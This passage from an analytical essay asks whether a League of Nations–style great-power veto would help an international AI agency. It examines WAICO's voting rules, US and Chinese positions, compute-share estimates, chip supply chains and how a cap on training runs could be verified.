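Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A rich host country could gain influence through such funding without extra votes, though the need for Council approval gives the other members some protection.

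A member can leave easily by giving at least a year's written notice, though it still owes any unpaid contributions. Unlike the Covenant, the agreement does not require a member to fulfill every obligation before leaving.

### How WAICO's Council votes

Under Article 7, the Council can decide only if two thirds of all members attend. It first seeks consensus, but if members cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting. A single objection can therefore delay a decision, but no member has a veto.

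The numbers in the table follow from these rules, assuming that nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed with only a quorum present | Votes needed with everyone present | Opponents needed to block with everyone present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, and one vote among three. But two thirds of 20 is more than 13, and two thirds of two is more than one. His figures could be right only if someone abstained, because international bodies usually don't count abstainers as members "voting". He is right about the larger problem. If WAICO started with three members, two governments could run it, and it would be worldwide in name only.

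Those two need not include China. In a body of three, the other two members could meet without it and outvote it when it attended. With 38 members present, China would need 12 others to block a decision. In practice, China is unlikely to lose important votes, since it recruited the members and hosts the headquarters. The United States had a similar advantage when it proposed the Baruch Plan.

China's choice is therefore some evidence against a strict version of step 3. A great power founded a body in which it has no veto, although it could have written one into the first draft. But this is weak evidence of what China would accept from a body that could inspect its laboratories or limit their computing power.

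### Signatures and ratifications

Reports leave some doubt about whether the 29 signatories included China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions China's signature separately from those of the 29 countries' representatives. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which makes 28, so China is presumably the 29th. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* states that Russia, China and 27 other states signed.

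On 30 and 31 July, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). These eight signatures should have brought the total from 29 to 37, but by November China's government was referring to 38 founding members. Another country may have signed on a different day, or the original count may have left out China. The first explanation seems likelier, given how well the other two reports agree.

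The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization takes effect after three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, in a decision reproduced by Beijing Daily (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China was the first founding member to approve it and that preparations for full operation were continuing. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications.

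Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the WAICO agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and has probably confused the two. Unless a third state ratified with little publicity, WAICO was still not legally in force at the end of November.

WAICO's threshold for entry into force is very low for a body that calls itself global. Unlike the UN Charter and the test-ban treaty, its agreement does not require any particular state to ratify, not even China. The founders ensured that no absent power could stop WAICO from starting, but accepted the risk that it would start with very few members.

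### American-led groups

The United States has preferred looser arrangements. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of semiconductors, minerals and other things that AI depends on. It began with a non-binding declaration, and by the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories. At a summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

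In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed another declaration, agreeing to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. A Chinese spokesperson responded that her government opposed closed and exclusive groupings, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

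A government that coordinates a voluntary group has little need for a veto. The State Department can decide what to propose, and no majority can oblige the United States to do anything. The weakness of this arrangement is that the other members cannot be obliged to do anything either.

Some countries belong to both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so its government evidently saw no need to choose between them. The two groups' work overlaps only in part, although UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* relays the view that they are competitors.

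| Body | United States | China | How it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI, 2020 | Founding member | Outside | Unanimity is the normal rule at the OECD, its home since 2024 | Advice and practical tools |
| UN dialogue, 2026 | Takes part | Takes part | Makes no binding decisions | Discussion |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | Leads | Outside | Non-binding declarations | Security of supply chains |
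| WAICO, signed 2026 | Outside | Founder | Consensus, then two thirds | Training, access and shared standards |

### What the two governments want

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. But he rejected any form of global regulation that could control or restrain AI, and said the United States would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. At the UN in 2025, American officials had already rejected centralised international governance of AI.

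A veto would protect the United States from being outvoted, but it would not fully answer this objection, because Trump objected to any international body with power over AI. In that respect he resembles the irreconcilables of 1919, who would have refused the League on any terms. His government is more flexible in practice, since it attended the UN dialogue and has negotiated with China about AI risks. A later president might also disagree with him, as the changes in American policy towards UNESCO suggest.

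China's case for WAICO rests on representation. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave this argument some support in Shanghai the day after the signing, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

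The argument also serves China's interests. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Equal votes support that portrayal because they give Laos the same formal power as China. Special votes for the strongest states would have undermined it.

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Under the agreement any state can apply, and the Council decides on applications, so China alone could not keep the United States out if the Council went to a vote. The United States would have one vote among 39 and would need 13 other members to block a decision, which would be difficult in an organisation whose founding members include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. But even if the United States lost every vote, WAICO could do very little to it. The American refusal to join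 probably has less to do with the voting rule than with who founded the organisation and whether the United States would gain anything from it.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, also discussed an emergency mechanism for each country to notify the other of serious AI incidents, to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis.

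By mid-November the mechanism was still not operational, and the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Bessent said the talks around the APEC summit would cover how the two sides could warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in Bessent's words (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi also told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. When an interviewer asked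 what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

These talks have covered military uses of AI, which WAICO's agreement leaves out. Perhaps the two sides could discuss these uses because each can in effect veto any new commitment, and no third country can outvote either of them. This is almost exactly the arrangement that the argument for great-power vetoes recommends, and after two months it had produced a statement of principle and an unfinished warning system. It is too early to call that a failure, especially since the talks went ahead even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

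The warning system may be harder to agree on than the statement about weapons. A duty to report serious incidents would be a standing obligation, and the two governments would have to settle who decides that an incident is serious, a question similar to one that Article 16 of the Covenant left open. If each country judged its own incidents, it could stay silent about the most embarrassing ones. If the other country could demand a report, each would have to accept questions about its most secret laboratories.

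## Whether the League lesson holds for an AI agency

The United States, which was not a League member, supplied only about 5% of Italy's petroleum before the League considered an oil embargo in 1935. An AI agency that began without the United States would be missing more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. The argument's first step, that absence causes failure, is therefore stronger for AI than for the League, at least for an agency that tries to limit the most powerful models. It is much less certain whether a veto would solve the problem and what drawbacks it would have.

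### Computing power with and without the two powers

Computing power is easier to count than most other inputs to AI, because it depends on specialised chips that appear in customs records. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI used such records to estimate where the chips had gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the computing power added since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

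Other estimates differ a little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China had about 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. The table subtracts the absent states' shares from each total.

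| Members of the agency | Computing power added since 2022 | AI supercomputers, March 2025 | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country except China | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | 25% | 31% |
| Every country except both | 18% | 10% | 16% |

These are upper limits, because no agency will have every other country as a member. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the whole European Union below 5%. The American share is also growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on Epoch's figures, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

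The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its numbers for China as lower bounds because the country publishes little about its computing infrastructure. China's share also depends on the measure used. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to 何, but they are weaker on average.

Location is also a poor guide to who uses a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. American and Chinese developers therefore use part of the 18% outside the two powers, although a host government can still regulate a data centre on its territory.

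The remainder is even smaller for frontier AI. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. An agency that included neither country could limit almost none of that training.

It could still do a good deal of research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If 18% of that is outside the two powers, other countries have the equivalent of about 3.1 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the leading models of 2024, on 16,384 H100s, according to IT-Online's *Chinese innovation thrives on AI chip export controls* (2025). Other countries could match that by pooling about 0.5% of their capacity.

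### What other states control

Some smaller states have a strong position in the chip industry. IT-Online describes the Dutch company ASML as dominant in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the smallest circuits. It lists two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron as the makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It had 70.4% of the world market for contract chip-making in 2025, against 5.2% for SMIC, its main Chinese competitor (Castro Bugarín (2026), in *El "epicentro" de la IA*).

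In principle, then, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could slow the growth of computing power in both great powers, though they could not remove the chips already installed. American technology companies have to import nearly all the AI chips they use in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

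There are several reasons to doubt that an agency could use these advantages. Hosting a factory or a company's headquarters does not by itself give a government control over the supply. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) surveyed the positions of 47 countries and territories and found that the two are often in different places. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also rely on the United States for their security, so they would be very reluctant to cut off its supply of chips. China claims Taiwan and would oppose its membership, so an agency that included China would probably lack the territory where most of the chips are made.

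The United States already uses the chip supply for its own purposes. Under a rule issued on 16 November 2026, suppliers need an American licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* expresses doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. If the department does, the United States could influence how much computing power some of an agency's members have, whether or not it joins the agency itself.

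Chip controls also leak, as the League's sanctions did. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. A group of smaller states would probably find smuggling even harder to stop than the United States has.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia, and about a third of the computing power they could use to train the most advanced models. If the host countries joined an AI agency and admitted inspectors to these data centres, the agency could learn something about Chinese frontier development even without China as a member.

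Market access has been less effective than its supporters hoped. The European Union's data-protection law changed practice in other countries because foreign companies wanted to keep selling in Europe. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that the EU's AI Act has not yet done the same. It may be too early to tell, since the Act is still taking effect in stages. But market rules can only influence models that companies want to sell, and a laboratory might use its most powerful model only internally.

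Smaller states' best claim to influence is perhaps in testing AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, while its American counterpart has $15 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. British developers released only one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers. A country can evidently become good at evaluating AI without building much of it, though its testers still need developers to give them access to their models.

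### Functions that need both powers

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. In its account, different groups of countries would handle different functions, because some require every state to take part and others may be possible only among states with the right capabilities or shared aims.

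Limits on frontier training are a matter of collective security, and they need both the United States and China. Without the United States, most of the relevant computing power would be outside the agreement. An agreement without China looks better in the table, at 90%, but that figure is misleading because the American government would have little reason to hold back its own developers while Chinese ones continued. Inspections also need both countries to take part, since inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them in.

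Research, technical standards and help for poorer countries can start without the United States or China. An agency could fund safety research, train officials and give developing countries computing time, much of which WAICO already plans to do. Its standards would not bind American or Chinese developers, but some might adopt them. Shared evaluation could start only in part, because anyone can test a published model but testing a closed one requires the developer's cooperation.

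Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Much of that work could begin without American or Chinese consent to any limits.

Others doubt that the world needs a new agency. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that the risks are too varied and the great powers too divided for a single body. He would rather have existing UN agencies develop voluntary frameworks, mainly for civilian uses. As evidence of the divisions, he cites the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, when India, Russia and three other states voted against and China was among eight that abstained. But the Assembly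 still adopted the resolution, which Russia could have vetoed in the Security Council. The vote therefore also shows that a body without vetoes can adopt recommendations over a great power's objection.

The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that having many bodies carries its own risk, because dissatisfied governments can look for a friendlier one or create their own. China has done this with WAICO, and the United States with Pax Silica.

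### Whether a veto would bring them in

Among writers interested in AI, Van der Merwe and Hadshar make the best-developed case for a veto. Their reasoning about the UN Charter applies fairly directly to an AI agency, although they do not design one. A government that expects AI to affect the military balance will not let other states limit it by majority vote, and it will not accept a veto for its rival unless it has one too.

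Proposals for a strong agency without vetoes make the case for vetoes more convincing. Huang wants an intergovernmental body that can make and enforce binding decisions, with equal votes for states in its main organs so that technologically advanced countries cannot dominate it. The body would also run a technology-transfer fund, which the advanced members would pay for. The strongest argument for equal votes is that they would give developing countries real influence. But the two states expected to supply most of the money and technology would each have one vote, and they would surely want some way to block demands they thought excessive.

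It is hard to tell what China would require. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That could mean the Security Council, where China has a veto, or the General Assembly, where it has no veto but can usually expect support from many developing countries.

The present American government opposes global regulation in principle, and a veto would not change that. A future government may take a different view. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Understanding AI reports that they are expected to make AI regulation a priority. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A treaty would still need a president willing to ratify it and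 the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which would have to include Republicans.

A veto is therefore probably necessary for an agency that could impose new limits on American or Chinese developers. Whether it would be enough depends on what else is in the treaty.

### A training cap with two vetoes

Suppose a treaty prohibits its members from allowing training runs (the computations that produce AI models) above a fixed size on their territory, and requires them to admit inspectors to large data centres at short notice. A Council of 15 states makes all further decisions by a two-thirds majority that must include the United States and China. This treaty does not follow any published proposal, and the argument from it is an inference from the League's history, not a view put forward by Huang, Nabil, or van der Merwe and Hadshar.

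| Situation | Council vote needed? | What the American veto can do |
|---|---|---|
| Other members want a lower cap | Yes | Block it |
| An American company wants to exceed the cap | No | Nothing, because the treaty already forbids it |
| The United States wants a higher cap or an exemption | Yes | Nothing, and China can block the request |
| Inspectors ask to enter a data centre in Virginia | No | Nothing, because the treaty already requires access |
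| Other members accuse the United States of exceeding the cap | Yes | Block an official finding |
| Other members accuse China of exceeding the cap | Yes | Nothing, and China can block an official finding |

The veto blocks new decisions, but the cap and the inspections bind the United States from the day it joins. A senator who disliked them would be in much the same position as the senators who asked Wilson in August 1919 about the automatic boycott, which no Council vote could have prevented.

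The veto would also make the cap harder to change. If the United States later decided the cap was too low, it would need China's agreement to raise it. Persia's vote similarly stopped the Assembly from softening Article 10 in 1923. China could also exceed the cap secretly and veto a finding against itself, while the United States was still bound. The American government would then have to choose between complying, leaving and breaking the treaty on its own judgement.

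The drafters could avoid the Senate's objection by making everything depend on a vote. The Council would set the cap each year and approve each inspection, and either the United States or China could refuse. The Charter dealt with the Covenant's automatic duties in the same way. This arrangement would make the veto much more valuable, but the agency could do nothing in a year when the two powers disagreed.

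A compromise might be a two-year cap that lapses unless both powers renew it. Neither power would be committed for long, and inspectors could work without a vote while the cap was in force. However, a developer could prepare a very large training run to start the day after the cap expired.

### Other inducements

A reservation can limit a standing obligation. The Senate might consent to the cap on condition that it bound American developers only when Congress agreed, much as Lodge's reservation left Congress to decide whether the United States would act under Article 10. But China would almost certainly demand the same exemption, and with both reservations the cap would be little more than a recommendation.

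Civil aviation gives states a milder protection than a veto. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization, lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation. Huang thinks this openness led to nearly universal adoption. The same rule could work well for AI standards on testing or incident reports, where one state's departure does limited harm. It would not work for a cap on the size of training runs, since announcing an enormous run does not make it less dangerous.

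Narrower duties are more promising. Huang suggests a framework convention, followed by protocols that add obligations as states become willing to accept them. Separate bodies for evaluating models or sharing computing power could have their own voting rules. The United States and China could then join the convention without accepting a cap, and a veto would be needed only in a protocol that threatened their interests. However, states might sign the convention and never agree on a demanding protocol.

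The other members would give up less by guaranteeing the United States and China seats than by granting them vetoes. Like the IAEA, an AI agency could reserve places on its board for the most technologically advanced members, and both countries would easily qualify. They would have information and influence but could be outvoted. The superpowers accepted that risk in the IAEA, which did not inspect their weapons plants, but the United States and China would risk much more in an agency that inspected their laboratories.

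Weighted votes would be an awkward compromise. If votes followed Epoch's estimate of computing power added since 2022, the United States would have 72% and could pass any decision alone under a two-thirds rule. Under the 85% rule that the IMF uses for its most important decisions, the United States could block a proposal alone but China, with 10%, could not. If votes followed the number of chips instead, China would have about 18% and could also block proposals. The two governments would therefore have strong reason to argue over the statistics, and a formula that gave both of them a blocking share would in effect give each a veto.

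A right to leave protects a state from duties that its veto does not cover, but the length of notice is hard to set. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow roughly sixfold over the two years' notice that the Covenant required, and a government that thought its rival was cheating would not want to wait that long. If the notice were very short, a state could build up its data centres under the cap and leave as soon as it was ready to train something larger. Allowing a quick exit only when inspectors reported a serious breach would help with both problems, provided that no government could veto the inspectors' report.

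Reservations, narrower duties and withdrawal rights limit what a state has to do, while reserved seats and weighted votes only increase its influence over later decisions. If the United States mainly fears being bound by the treaty itself, as many senators did in 1919, limits on its obligations should do more to attract it than added influence would.

### The cost of two vetoes

If the two countries that host most frontier developers could veto enforcement, the agency could never take action against them. Epoch estimates that they have 82% of the computing power added since 2022. Compulsory measures could therefore reach at most the remaining 18%, the same share an agency would cover if neither country joined. Their membership would add only what they did willingly, such as reporting incidents, paying for research and admitting inspectors.

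Even the 18% might be too high, because a veto can also protect friends. The United States could block measures against an American company's data centre in another country, and China could do the same for a partner. Van der Merwe and Hadshar blame the broad use of the veto for making the UN "pretty ineffectual" during the Cold War. They write that both superpowers were using it on matters other than war and peace within a couple of years, but this is true only of the Soviet Union. The United States did not cast its first veto until 1970, because it seldom needed one to get its way. In an AI agency, the power with fewer friends would probably use its veto more.

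The obvious reply is that an agency could not act against the United States or China without their consent anyway, so giving up the formal power to do so loses very little. Smaller states have few means of coercing either country, and one of those, the chip supply, is risky to use. This reply is convincing for penalties.

The League argument for vetoes is less convincing for findings of fact than for penalties. The IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in 2025 although Russia and China voted no. An AI agency without vetoes could announce that an American or Chinese developer had exceeded the cap, even if it could do nothing more. The announcement might influence investors, customers, voters and the other great power. A veto over findings would allow a great power to block such announcements, for no good reason if the concern was only about penalties.

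This suggests limiting the vetoes to penalties and new restrictions and leaving inspectors free to publish what they find. None of the authors discussed above proposes exactly this division, though it resembles the great powers' agreement in 1945 that no state could veto a discussion in the Security Council. The United States and China might still refuse it. A published finding could give other countries grounds for sanctions, and both governments would worry about inspectors revealing military or commercial secrets.

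### Differences between the League and an AI agency

The League dealt mainly with the conduct of governments, whereas private companies do most frontier AI development. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI. Article 16 of the Covenant did require governments to control private trade, but customs officers already knew how to stop a shipment, while governments today know much less about what AI developers are doing.

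Delo reports that neither American federal law nor the White House's voluntary accord with the companies requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has more power over its companies but has divided supervision among several agencies. Some of these lack the necessary expertise, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Even if both governments wanted to honour a treaty obligation to report, each would first need new laws or new offices. In the United States, either step would involve the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties.

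Nabil goes further and argues that the number and variety of private developers make a body like the IAEA unsuitable for AI. That seems exaggerated for frontier models, since so few companies own most of the computing power. His argument is stronger for smaller models, which a great many organisations can train.

AI also changes much faster than the matters the Covenant covered. If a treaty capped training runs at ten times the size of today's largest, and runs grew as fast as the chip sales Josh You measured, developers would reach the cap in about two and a half years. The League's 1921 amendments to Article 16 went unratified for much longer than that, and IAEA members have not brought a 1999 amendment into force. A fixed cap may also become too generous as methods improve. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, does about as well on several tests as Grok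 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. The Council would have to revise its limits often, and if two powers held vetoes, either could block a revision.

Germany and Soviet Russia were also outside the League in 1920, but the Senate's terms for American entry did not depend on either of them joining. An AI agency has to attract two rivals, the United States and China. Trump has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Even a president who favoured limits would probably refuse them unless China accepted the same ones. Requiring both countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect would help, because neither would be bound before the other. But either could then prevent the agency from starting, and the two might prefer to negotiate without other members.

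Verification may be the most serious difference. Everyone could see Japanese troops in Manchuria and Italian troops in Ethiopia, and the governments of the 1930s disagreed mainly about what to do. An AI training run takes place inside a building where many computers may be doing other work. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity. Epoch AI, for example, puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. But outsiders cannot easily tell which customers are using a data centre or what they are training.

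Because AI depends on physical chips, inspectors' task is somewhat easier than Nabil suggests when he contrasts digital AI with nuclear plants. Inspectors could track the output of a few factories, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Researchers can also sometimes learn about hardware from a finished model. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them. But the highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the lowest. Inspectors with a right of entry should be able to produce more accurate counts, and they would need to before either power would limit its own developers based on their reports.
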